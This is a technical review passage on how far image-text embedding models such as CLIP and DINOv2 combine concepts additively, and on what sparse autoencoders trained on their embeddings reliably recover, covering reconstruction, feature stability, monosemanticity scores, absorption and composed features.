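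Small networks could predict these models' embeddings even for new objects. Uselis and colleagues also fitted explicit formulas to the embeddings. Sums of attribute vectors recovered the attributes but not the objects. Adding a product of each object's attributes helped, and adding a single product of all the attributes in the scene worked best. Across about 500 models, this last formula fitted the embeddings better in models that recognised new objects more accurately. For CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered attributes but almost no objects.

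Multiplying each object's own attributes together still gives every object a vector that can be added to the others. The best formula instead takes a product over the whole scene, which does not split into one part per object, so an encoder that became better at binding new objects could become less additive.

### Can a cosine-scored space bind at all?

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training could fix CLIP's failures with binding, spatial position and negation. They claim to prove that a shared space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity cannot represent any of these if it also represents basic image content.

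The argument about binding starts from their claim that the embedding of two objects must be the scaled sum of the two separate embeddings. Next, an attribute should move an object's embedding slightly towards the text embedding of that attribute. For attribute $a$ and object $x$ this gives

$$i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a),$$

where $\delta$ is small and $p$ is whatever number keeps the length at 1. If the attribute is equally compatible with two objects, as red is with a car and a ball, then $p$ is the same for both. Adding the two objects gives the same vector whichever has which attribute.

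The second step assumes that an attribute adds the same vector to every object, with no remainder. Kang and colleagues tested adding random noise to each embedding, and report that swapped scenes still had a cosine similarity of approximately 1. But their condition for binding only requires the similarity to be less than 1. The invented example with remainders of length 0.2 meets this condition, with a similarity of 0.965. If each caption has the same embedding as its picture, the example also meets their conditions for objects and single attributes. The proof therefore rules out binding only in spaces where attributes add without a remainder.

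Uselis and colleagues give a more practical reply with models they trained from scratch. These models use 512-dimensional unit vectors and cosine scoring, and they bind attributes even for new objects. This work does not address position or negation, but the proofs about those have a similar weakness.

For position, Kang and colleagues consider three pictures of the same two objects. The first matches three captions, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, the second matches only $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the third only $t_3$. They place each picture as close as possible to its true captions and as far as possible from its false ones, which gives it the direction

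$$t_1+t_2+t_3, \qquad t_1+t_2-t_3, \qquad -t_1-t_2+t_3.$$

The second and third directions are exact opposites, so the first picture cannot be similar to both, even though it has something in common with each. The contradiction disappears if false captions are left out of the sum instead of subtracted. The directions are then $t_1+t_2+t_3$, $t_1+t_2$ and $t_3$. The first picture is similar to both of the others, and every picture is closer to its true captions than to its false ones.

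For negation, the same kind of optimisation places "not a chair" directly opposite "chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures match both negated captions. Adding a direction $n$ shared by all negated captions solves this. If "not a chair" points along $n$ minus the chair vector and the object vectors are perpendicular, two negated captions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while "chair" and "not a chair" have a similarity of −0.71.

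Kang and colleagues also argue that transforming CLIP's existing embeddings cannot help, but the matrix from *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* does help with familiar objects. Training it on half of What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations, also raised accuracy on the other half from 31% to 54%.

Kang and colleagues had tried two such repairs, retraining CLIP and training a small network to score its embeddings. Both scored near the guessing rate of 25% on the same benchmark, What'sUp. But the training scenes were artificial, so the repairs may have failed to transfer to new pictures.

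Their own solution keeps the vectors for all patches and words and trains a small network on the grid of similarities between them. It scored 64% on What'sUp and 40% on a binding benchmark where the underlying CLIP model scored 20%. Real encoders evidently lose or misalign a good deal of information when they condense a scene into one vector, although the geometry doesn't make this inevitable.

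## What sparse autoencoders recover from image embeddings

The tests so far suggest that image embeddings are only partly additive, but sparse autoencoders can rebuild most of an embedding from a few features. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the embeddings that CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 produce for COCO photographs and captions. AIMv2 learned by predicting image patches and text one piece at a time.

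They compared several kinds of autoencoder with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method that also rebuilds vectors as positively weighted sums of learned directions but does not favour sums with few terms. At the same number of active features, the autoencoders had a higher R² on every encoder, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the other autoencoders. Comparing the methods this way puts the older one at a disadvantage, so its lower R² is weak evidence about the embeddings themselves.

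Dhimoïla and colleagues give figures for six encoders. Their sparse autoencoders have eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions, and about 20 features are active per embedding. The last column shows results for a training objective modified to reward activating the same features for an image and its caption.

| Encoder | R², standard training | R², modified training |
|---|---|---|
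| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 | 0.837 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 | 0.885 |

Part of such a score can come from the difference between images and captions. Both experiments mix the two, and Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate R² from a single overall mean. Suppose half the embeddings are images and half are captions, unrelated items within each group have an average similarity of 0.3, and images are perpendicular to captions. The gap between the two groups would make up about 18% of the variance. An autoencoder can explain that share with one feature for images and one for captions.

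*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports an R² of 0.67 for a large CLIP model with 20 active features, using only ImageNet photographs. The paper used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which also trains smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct embeddings on their own. In the paper's measurements, this lowers R² by only 2 or 3 points, so it probably does not explain the whole gap from the table's 0.79.

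### Which features return in a second training run

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice can produce two different dictionaries. If the features reflect the encoder, both runs should find them. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. Stability, defined as the average cosine similarity of the pairs, was only 0.16.

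Most of these features hardly contribute to the reconstructions, however. The 512 with the highest average activation account for about 99% of all activation, and their stability was 0.92. They contribute about 0.115 of the overall average of 0.16, so the other 3,584 have an average stability of at most about 0.05. Even unrelated directions would score above zero, because the pairing picks out similar ones, so the rarely used features are essentially new in every run.

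Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the frequently used features are reliable and the rest should be interpreted with caution. The frequent ones stand for things like "red" or "two women", while the rare ones include "yaks" and Valentine's Day hearts. A rare feature may appear in one dictionary but not another, which makes it harder to tell whether an encoder recognises something unusual, such as a rare disease.

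Two features can also point in similar directions but affect the encoder's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed one feature's contribution from every patch vector at one layer, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the matching feature from another training run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

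Li tested three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, and the share of pairs that passed ranged from 12% to 70% across them. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second autoencoder had random directions. The test left out features that were active in very few images, so rarity alone cannot explain the failures. But Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 photographs, and a larger collection might give more consistent features.

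At the layer where Li removed the features, the relative squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. With $c = 0.92$ and equal strengths, this stays below 0.25 only if $\rho$ is at least 0.95. A stability of 0.92 therefore shows that two runs found similar directions, but not that their features are interchangeable.

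### Features for images and features for captions

Papadimitriou and colleagues also measured how much of each feature's activation came from images and how much from captions. In all four encoders, most features responded almost exclusively to one or the other, and the most active features did so even more consistently. This seems odd for encoders like CLIP, which learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

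The autoencoder's threshold can make a feature activate only on captions even when its direction separates captions from images poorly. Suppose a feature activates only when an embedding's dot product with its direction exceeds 0.5. If captions give values between 0.3 and 0.6 and images give values between 0.2 and 0.48, the two ranges overlap heavily, but only captions activate the feature. Consistent with this, Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features whose directions were almost useless for telling images from captions.

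With their modified training, Dhimoïla and colleagues instead found that most features responded to both images and captions. A few very active features responded to only one and acted mainly as constant offsets for images or text. R² barely changed. Whether an autoencoder's features are specific to images therefore depends partly on its training, and one cannot tell from R² which dictionary is closer to the encoder's own concepts.

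They confirmed this on synthetic embeddings built from known concepts. When the shared concepts had the same direction in images and text, the standard autoencoder's features matched the true pattern of concept use with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the modified one. Both reconstructed the embeddings with an R² of at least 0.99. These embeddings were exact sparse sums by construction, so even perfect additivity and near-perfect reconstruction do not guarantee that an autoencoder learns the right features.

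### Whether a feature responds to one thing

To measure whether a feature responds to one kind of picture, Pach and colleagues developed a monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ from a separate encoder, DINOv2. Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 and both activate a feature at 1, while a photograph of a ruler has a similarity of 0 to each and activates the feature at 0.1. The score is then 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

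In the last layer of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.82 in a Matryoshka autoencoder with as many features as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 in one with 64 times as many. The best scores overstate the improvement, because a feature that responds only to two near-identical photographs would score close to 1. But about 90% of the features in the smaller autoencoder scored higher than the original neurons. Results were similar for SigLIP, AIMv2 and WebSSL, an encoder trained without captions.

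Nearly every image activates an original neuron to some degree, so the neuron's score of 0.01 is close to the average similarity of all image pairs. Unrelated ImageNet photographs must therefore have an average similarity near zero in DINOv2. If the same is true of Zaazou and Thomas's pasted composites, a shared direction contributed almost nothing to DINOv2's score of 0.66, and DINOv2 is about as additive as CLIP in their test.

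People mostly agree with the monosemanticity score. When Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, the majority answer matched the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 57% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The choice of DINOv2 to judge image similarity also seems to matter little, since a supplement to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows very similar patterns with CLIP. However, the score is higher for features that respond to pictures that look alike as a whole. A feature for "red" could be clear to a person and still score low, because red cars and red flowers have little else in common.

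Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used categories instead of similarity. ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to a tree of concepts called WordNet, where orcas and grey whales both come under "whale". They looked for features that respond to all the classes in a higher category and to no others. Of the 491,520 features in autoencoders trained on the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, 479 matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the original dimensions. The matched categories included whales, woodwind instruments and warships. DINOv2 learned without labels or captions, so these groupings are good evidence that an autoencoder can find real structure. The matching features were only about 0.1% of the total, although many of the others were inactive or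 responded to a single class.

Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the features. For DINOv2, using the features instead of the original embeddings raised accuracy slightly on ImageNet, from 83.2% to 83.8%, and on pencil sketches of the same classes, from 62.2% to 63.4%. It lowered accuracy on artistic renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures, from 75.2% to 66.3%. The features evidently keep most of the information a classifier needs for ordinary photographs and sketches, but lose some that it needs for artistic renditions.

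Newer work casts doubt on whether any one score captures interpretability. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer. They gave a language model captions of the patches that activate a feature, asked it to describe the feature, and then asked it to predict the feature's activations on other patches from that description. The correlation between predicted and true activations is the feature's explanation score. These are their results for DINOv2 on 100 ImageNet classes:

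| Autoencoder | Features active | R² | Monosemanticity | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.93 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.43 |

Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, taking the one that best fits what is left of the vector. It has the highest explanation score here and the lowest monosemanticity. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders have almost the same R², but their explanation scores differ by more than a factor of three. Across all 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset, R² ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, while no explanation score exceeded 0.44.

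Explanation scores can be low even when the features are clear, because the captions discard visual detail and many of the resulting descriptions were generic. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the method's scores with people's and found a correlation of 0.62, but they tested only two features and 14 images, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to strong. The disagreement between the measures is clearer than the result of any one of them.

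### Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature can look meaningful without affecting what the encoder does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested for this by changing features in patch vectors and observing the effect on later predictions. A classifier using CLIP's vectors labelled one photograph as a blue jay. When they suppressed a feature that responds to blue feathers, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a feature for sand made a segmentation model relabel a beach as earth and water, while the rest of the picture kept its labels.

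These edits test the feature's direction, not the quality of the whole sum. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after each edit, so the new vector is

$$x' = x + (z_k' - z_k)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction and $z_k$ and $z_k'$ are its old and new activations. The edit would work equally well if the autoencoder explained only half of $x$. The evidence is also a set of chosen examples, without success rates.

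Pach and colleagues measured how often editing a sparse autoencoder feature has the intended effect on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They raised the activation of one feature in CLIP's patch vectors and gave LLaVA unrelated tasks, such as inventing a holiday. For 100 features, 42% of the answers both included the feature's concept and followed the instruction. The rate was 36% for an alternative method, which adds the difference between the average vectors of images with and without the concept. When the aim was to suppress a concept while keeping descriptions of unrelated images correct, the autoencoder succeeded 53% of the time and the alternative 33%. The features are more precise than simple averages, but about half of the edits still fail. Pach and colleagues note that a feature for golden retrievers can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog.

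Stevens and colleagues also used features to compare encoders. CLIP had one feature for Brazil, which responded to the national flag and to views of Rio de Janeiro, and another for accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They found no equivalents in DINOv2 and attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. This explanation is plausible, but rare features are unstable across training runs, so an encoder may represent a concept that one dictionary lacks. Training several dictionaries per encoder would make the comparison more convincing.

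### A dictionary of words

SpLiCE avoids unstable features by using a fixed list of words and phrases as its dictionary, which also gives every feature a name. Bhalla and colleagues typically used 5 to 20 of these terms per image. When they classified images by comparing the embeddings rebuilt from these terms with class names, accuracy was close to that of the original embeddings and well above that of random or learned dictionaries.

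Because SpLiCE's concepts have names, users can also remove specific ones from an embedding. On photographs of celebrities, CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses was 91%, and SpLiCE's was 88%. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered SpLiCE's accuracy to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

The rebuilt embeddings were nevertheless a poor match for the originals, with a cosine similarity often no higher than 15,000 random directions gave. Random directions are a strong baseline. By a rough calculation, the closest of 15,000 has a cosine of about 0.18 with any given vector in 512 dimensions. Choosing 20 directions one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones leave over, raises the cosine to nearly 0.7, even if the vector is pure noise.

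If the mismatch comes from non-semantic noise in CLIP's embeddings, as Bhalla and colleagues believe, SpLiCE loses nothing that classification needs.

A less favourable explanation is that classification is too easy a test. If the dictionary contained every class name, SpLiCE could describe each image using only the closest one. This description would always give the same answer as CLIP, but it would omit everything else in the picture and might have a low cosine similarity with the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues found that adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary increased accuracy significantly. High accuracy therefore shows that the words preserve an image's similarity to class names, but not that the image embedding is a sum of words.

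The part of each embedding that SpLiCE leaves out could also contain meaningful information that word embeddings represent badly, such as which colour belongs to which object. Dhimoïla and colleagues rebuilt OpenCLIP's embeddings with an R² of 0.75 from about 20 learned features, so much of what a dictionary of words misses may well have regular structure. To test whether the missing part is more than noise, one could train classifiers to identify objects or their attributes from it.

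### What a high R² can show

An informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model, illustrates why a high R² can be weak evidence of linear composition. The experimenter sorted the model's activations into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster, so no activation was represented as a sum of features. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders do, though better ones often exceed 90%. On a quick inspection, the clusters also seemed to represent single concepts.

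Clustering can perform this well only if the activations form tight groups or vary mainly along a few directions. If they were normally distributed with variance spread evenly over the model's 512 dimensions, 16,000 clusters could explain at most about 4% of it. Tight groups or a few dominant directions make a high R² easy to achieve, whether or not the activations are sums of concepts.

Image embeddings seem harder to summarise in this way. When Pach and colleagues allowed their CLIP autoencoder only one active feature per image on average, which is close to clustering, R² was 0.31. It rose to 0.67 with 20 features and 0.75 with 50. Reconstructing CLIP's embeddings of photographs well therefore requires sums of several directions. But the same is true of almost any varied set of vectors, including random ones, and the directions need not correspond to concepts.

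In Li's controls, an autoencoder trained on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as SigLIP's patch vectors, but no other structure, left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for autoencoders trained on the real vectors. Autoencoders with fixed random directions left 14.0% unexplained, but used 929 active features per patch instead of 223. Even 223 features is a lot for vectors with 768 entries, which makes a high R² easier to reach.

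A low R² would be more informative. If an autoencoder with a large dictionary and many active features still explained little of the variance, the embeddings would probably not be sparse sums of the kind it looks for. A high R² rules out only this kind of failure, and an autoencoder can reach one while losing information that takes up a small share of the variance, such as which attribute belongs to which object. A better measure of concept structure would be how much higher the autoencoder's R² is than that of one trained on random data like Li's, with the same number of active features.

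## What additivity does and does not establish about autoencoder features

A perfect score on the canvas test would encourage anyone who trains sparse autoencoders on image embeddings, but it would not show that the autoencoder's features are the encoder's own concepts. The test doesn't involve a dictionary, and additive embeddings are compatible with many dictionaries. An autoencoder can also turn additive embeddings into lists of features that do not add.

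### One additive encoder, many dictionaries

Suppose a composite's embedding is exactly $w_a z_a + w_b z_b$. Now multiply every embedding by the same invertible matrix $M$, which rotates, stretches or shears the whole space. The result is

$$M z_{ab} = w_a\,M z_a + w_b\,M z_b,$$

so the fit is still exact and the weights are the same, even though every concept direction has changed. If the fit is imperfect, a rotation still preserves the weights and the cosine, while stretching can change both.

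We can also describe the same embeddings with different directions. Let a photo of a dog have the embedding (1, 0), a photo of a snowy field (0, 1) and their composite (0.5, 0.5). The obvious dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "snow". Another has the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It rebuilds the dog as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), the snowy field as half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1), and the composite as half of (1, 1). Both dictionaries rebuild all three embeddings exactly with nonnegative activations. The composite test gives weights of 0.5 and a cosine of 1 in either case.

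The test also doesn't measure sparsity, because the embeddings of composites could add exactly even if every picture's embedding had contributions from all of an encoder's concept directions.

Sparsity can make a dictionary unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that $M$ directions describe every embedding exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and that different sparse combinations give clearly different embeddings. It also assumes that the data include every combination of $K$ concepts at widely varying strengths. It proves that no other such dictionary can describe every embedding exactly with fewer than $K$ directions active at once. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions in total needs at least $2K$ active for some inputs. The proof assumes that a sparse dictionary exists, an assumption that composites cannot test.

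In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings from many models. The sparse codes were often more alike across models than the original embeddings were. This suggests that different encoders share some sparse structure, although using the same kind of autoencoder on all of them could also make the codes more alike.

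### Additive concepts can fail the test

The earlier example of shrunken pictures showed that an encoder can add perfectly and still fail the canvas test. This can also happen because the canvas changes which concepts are present. Suppose all concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A full-frame photo of a dog contains "dog" and "close-up", and a full-frame photo of a bicycle contains "bicycle" and "close-up". Placing both photos on the canvas removes "close-up" and adds "collage" and "white background". The best weighted sum of the two photos' embeddings then has a cosine similarity of only 0.41 to the composite's embedding, far below CLIP's 0.76, even though every embedding is an exact sum of its concepts.

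The control proposed earlier adds the embeddings of each picture alone in its own quarter of the canvas and subtracts the embedding of an empty canvas. This would raise the cosine to 0.87, and the prediction would then lack only "collage". A low score without this control is therefore weak evidence against using a sparse autoencoder on ordinary photographs.

### From additive embeddings to active features

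Even when embeddings add, the autoencoder's features may not. For feature $i$, the autoencoder's encoder computes $e_i\cdot x + \beta_i$, where $e_i$ is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\beta_i$ is a constant that combines the bias with the effect of subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$. A JumpReLU feature with threshold $\theta_i$ is active only if

$$e_i\cdot x > \theta_i - \beta_i.$$

A feature's dot product with a weighted sum of two embeddings is the weighted sum of its dot products with each one. CLIP's fitted weights for ImageNet photographs averaged about 0.47, so a feature that responds to only one of the pictures receives about half its usual input but must exceed the same threshold.

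Suppose every feature has a threshold of 0.3 and a constant of −0.2, so its dot product has to exceed 0.5. The other numbers are also invented:

| Feature | Dog photo | Bicycle photo | Sum with weights of 0.47 | Sum with weights of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| grass | 0.70 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| wheel | 0 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| outdoors | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
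| shadow | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

With weights of 0.47, the "grass" and "wheel" features switch off. With weights of 0.62, the value calculated earlier for exact addition, "wheel" stays on, but "shadow", which was too weak to register in either photo, switches on.

The bias also distorts the strength of features that stay active. The activation of "dog" is 1.20 − 0.20 = 1.00 for the photo alone, but 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36 for the sum with weights of 0.47. It falls to 0.36 rather than 0.47 because the bias does not shrink with the dot product. A plain ReLU feature has no separate threshold, but a negative bias has the same effect. With a bias of −0.2, a dot product of 0.3 activates the feature, but scaling it by 0.47 gives 0.14, which does not.

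*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU features separate concepts with a flat boundary, whereas TopK features separate them by angle. If the biases are negligible, halving an embedding does not change which features TopK selects. But when two pictures' embeddings are combined, features from both compete for the same $k$ places.

Suppose $k$ is 3, and the dog photo activates three features at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while the bicycle photo activates three others at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If each feature gets no input from the other photo, an equally weighted sum preserves the ranking of all six features. TopK then keeps all three dog features and none of the bicycle features. Whenever two pictures have no features in common, a TopK autoencoder drops at least half of the $2k$ features. BatchTopK can give a composite more features than either picture,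 but the composite's weakened features still have to rank high enough against those of other images in the batch.

### The feature-union test

A more direct test is to compare a composite's active features with the union of its parts' active features. Recall is the share of the union that is active in the composite, and precision is the share of the composite's active features that are in the union. In the JumpReLU example, the union is "dog", "grass", "wheel" and "outdoors". With weights of 0.47, recall is 0.5 and precision is 1. With weights of 0.62, both are 0.75.

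In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) ran this test on synthetic vectors and language models. In the basic synthetic version, they trained ReLU autoencoders on sums of 10 to 100 known directions in 50 dimensions. For pairs of directions, recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. With only 10 directions, narrow autoencoders lost expected features but rarely activated unexpected ones. However, each part entered the sum at full strength, so the test did not check whether features stay active when halved.

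The results for language models were much worse. Bolik and colleagues compared the features active at a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" with those active at the same noun after adding adjectives such as "yellow". Typically, 20% to 60% of the original features switched off, and the loss grew with each adjective. Of the switched-off features that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had faded, much as "grass" does in the example above: their input at the noun was close to zero rather than strongly negative.

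We can't tell from this whether the autoencoder or the language model is responsible, because the vector for "shovel" after "yellow" is not a known weighted sum. With composite images, one could separate the two causes. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an image encoder, so what follows is a proposal:

1. Embed each picture alone in its own quarter of the canvas, then embed the composite.
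2. Calculate the best weighted sum of the parts' embeddings and pass it through the autoencoder. Since this vector is additive by construction, any difference between its active features and the union comes from the autoencoder.
3. Pass the composite's real embedding through the autoencoder. Any difference between its active features and those of the weighted sum comes from the image encoder's departure from addition.
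4. Repeat the comparison with parts from other composites, because features that are active on nearly every image would otherwise inflate the scores.

TopK autoencoders are unsuitable for this test because, as Bolik and colleagues note, a new feature can become active only if another switches off.

Even if a composite's features match the union of its parts' features, their effects on later computation may not add. Later layers can make features reinforce or suppress one another, so *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring the effects of removing features one at a time and in groups. These interactions matter less for a final embedding, which people usually compare with other embeddings or feed to a linear classifier.

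### Composed features in exactly additive data

An autoencoder can also learn the wrong features from perfectly additive data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* shows this with four concepts, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input has one colour and one shape. A small network stores the concepts in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), blue at (−1, 0), circle at (0, 1) and square at (0, −1), so a red circle is the sum of red and circle, (1, 1). The autoencoders tended to learn features for combinations such as "red circle" rather than for individual colours and shapes. Changing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty, each over a hundredfold range, did not reliably prevent this.

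This happens because the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations. With separate features, a red circle needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. With a single "red circle" direction of length 1, at (0.71, 0.71), it needs one activation of 1.41. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, so the composed feature has the lower loss.

If the autoencoder is also shown colours and shapes on their own, the penalty favours the true features more. Red alone has a penalty of 1 with the true features but 1.41 with composed ones, because it needs 0.71 each of "red circle" and "red square". If a share $p$ of inputs are pairs, the average penalty is $1 + p$ for the true features and 1.41 for the composed ones, so the true features have the lower penalty whenever fewer than 41% of inputs are pairs. With 25% pairs, autoencoders found the true features more often, but some still learned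 composed ones. The penalty alone cannot explain those failures, so training may have settled on a suboptimal solution.

The composed directions are the true ones rotated by 45 degrees, and a composite-image probe cannot detect this kind of change. An extra penalty on similar directions did not help because the composed directions are exactly as far apart as the true ones.

This example is unusually hard because there are as many combinations as concepts. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 concepts but 100 combinations, each rare. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* predicts that autoencoders would learn the true features in that case, but leaves testing this to future work.

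Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *A is for Absorption* that hierarchies cause a similar problem. They trained an autoencoder on sums of four perpendicular directions. When the four concepts occurred independently, it learned one feature for each. When one concept appeared only together with another, as "dog" appears only with "animal", the autoencoder merged the two directions into one feature. The general feature then responded only when the specific concept was absent, so in image terms the "animal" feature would not respond to dogs.

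Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. In one, a feature for words starting with S did not respond to "short", because a feature for that word also encoded its first letter. Visual categories form similar hierarchies, so an apparent "animal" feature in an image autoencoder may miss some animals, and the images that activate it most strongly would not reveal this.

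### Newer methods and larger dictionaries

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested several newer autoencoders on additive data with hierarchies and correlated concepts, built from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. They used F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, to score how well each feature detected its closest concept. The best autoencoders averaged about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97. The autoencoders had only 4,096 features, too few to give every concept its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because real networks probably have more concepts than an autoencoder has features.

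In this test, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best features despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor features. On the synthetic hierarchies in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), however, matching pursuit recovered the true dictionary perfectly and Matryoshka training helped only occasionally. Overlap between directions may explain part of the disagreement. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap, matching pursuit's R² rose while its features got worse. The best method therefore seems to depend on how the concepts are arranged, and that arrangement is unknown for a real image encoder.

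*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the autoencoder's encoder and solves for the best activations for each input separately. In one experiment, recalculating the activations this way while keeping a trained ReLU dictionary fixed raised their correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98. Training with this procedure from the start recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models, it also made the dictionaries from separate training runs more similar.

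However, these synthetic concepts occurred independently, so the experiments do not show whether the method can separate concepts that usually appear together. Recalculating activations also helped little when the dictionary was poor. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, likewise identify learning the dictionary as the main obstacle. They found that autoencoders failed on new combinations of concepts even when the concepts mixed linearly.

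Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries can solve much of the problem. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on text embeddings from two models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders matched a feature in every larger one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also saw composed features separate as the dictionary grew. With 512 features, one feature for the initial letter "a" detected 96% of the test inputs starting with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature detected only 24%, because another feature had combined "a" with "ab". With 131,072, the figure was back to 95%, and "ab" had a separate feature. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use more features at once, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused it.

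The matches are consistent with real underlying units, but autoencoders of different sizes could make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues use the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true one, which leaves open whether its features would split further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features are neither complete nor indivisible. They showed that features can be divided by training another autoencoder on the dictionary's directions. Chanin and colleagues describe an example from related work, in which a feature for "Einstein" split into parts such as "German" and "physicist".

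Hierarchies also limit what a larger dictionary can recover. If "dog" never appears without "animal", the same embedding has several descriptions:

$$\text{animal} + \text{dog} = 1.5\,\text{animal} + (\text{dog} - 0.5\,\text{animal}).$$

The same two features are active in both descriptions, so both identify the same pictures as containing a dog. But their directions for "dog" differ, so adding one to the embedding of a car would have a different effect from adding the other. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a large enough dictionary recovers when such features are active, not that it recovers their exact directions.

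### Useful features that are not the encoder's units

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a feature is one of the encoder's own units. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends autoencoders for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Suppose a feature shows that many photographs in a collection of road accidents contain red cars. A researcher can confirm this by looking at the photographs, even if the encoder represents "red" and "car" separately. If the researcher then wants to find every red car, a classifier trained on labelled examples is probably a better tool, since classifiers outperformed autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench*.

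Even if an encoder's embeddings add perfectly, anyone who infers that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive, or who edits embeddings with a feature's direction, needs to test that use separately. An "animal" feature may be inactive on a picture of a dog because a more specific feature has absorbed the concept. Subtracting a composed "red car" feature to remove the colour would also remove part of the car.

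## Structures that a sum of single directions misses

When an autoencoder learns "red car" instead of "red", a better direction exists, but some concepts may have no single right direction. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle in which Monday follows Sunday, and a straight line cannot keep all seven days in order and also bring its two ends together.

### Circles for days and months

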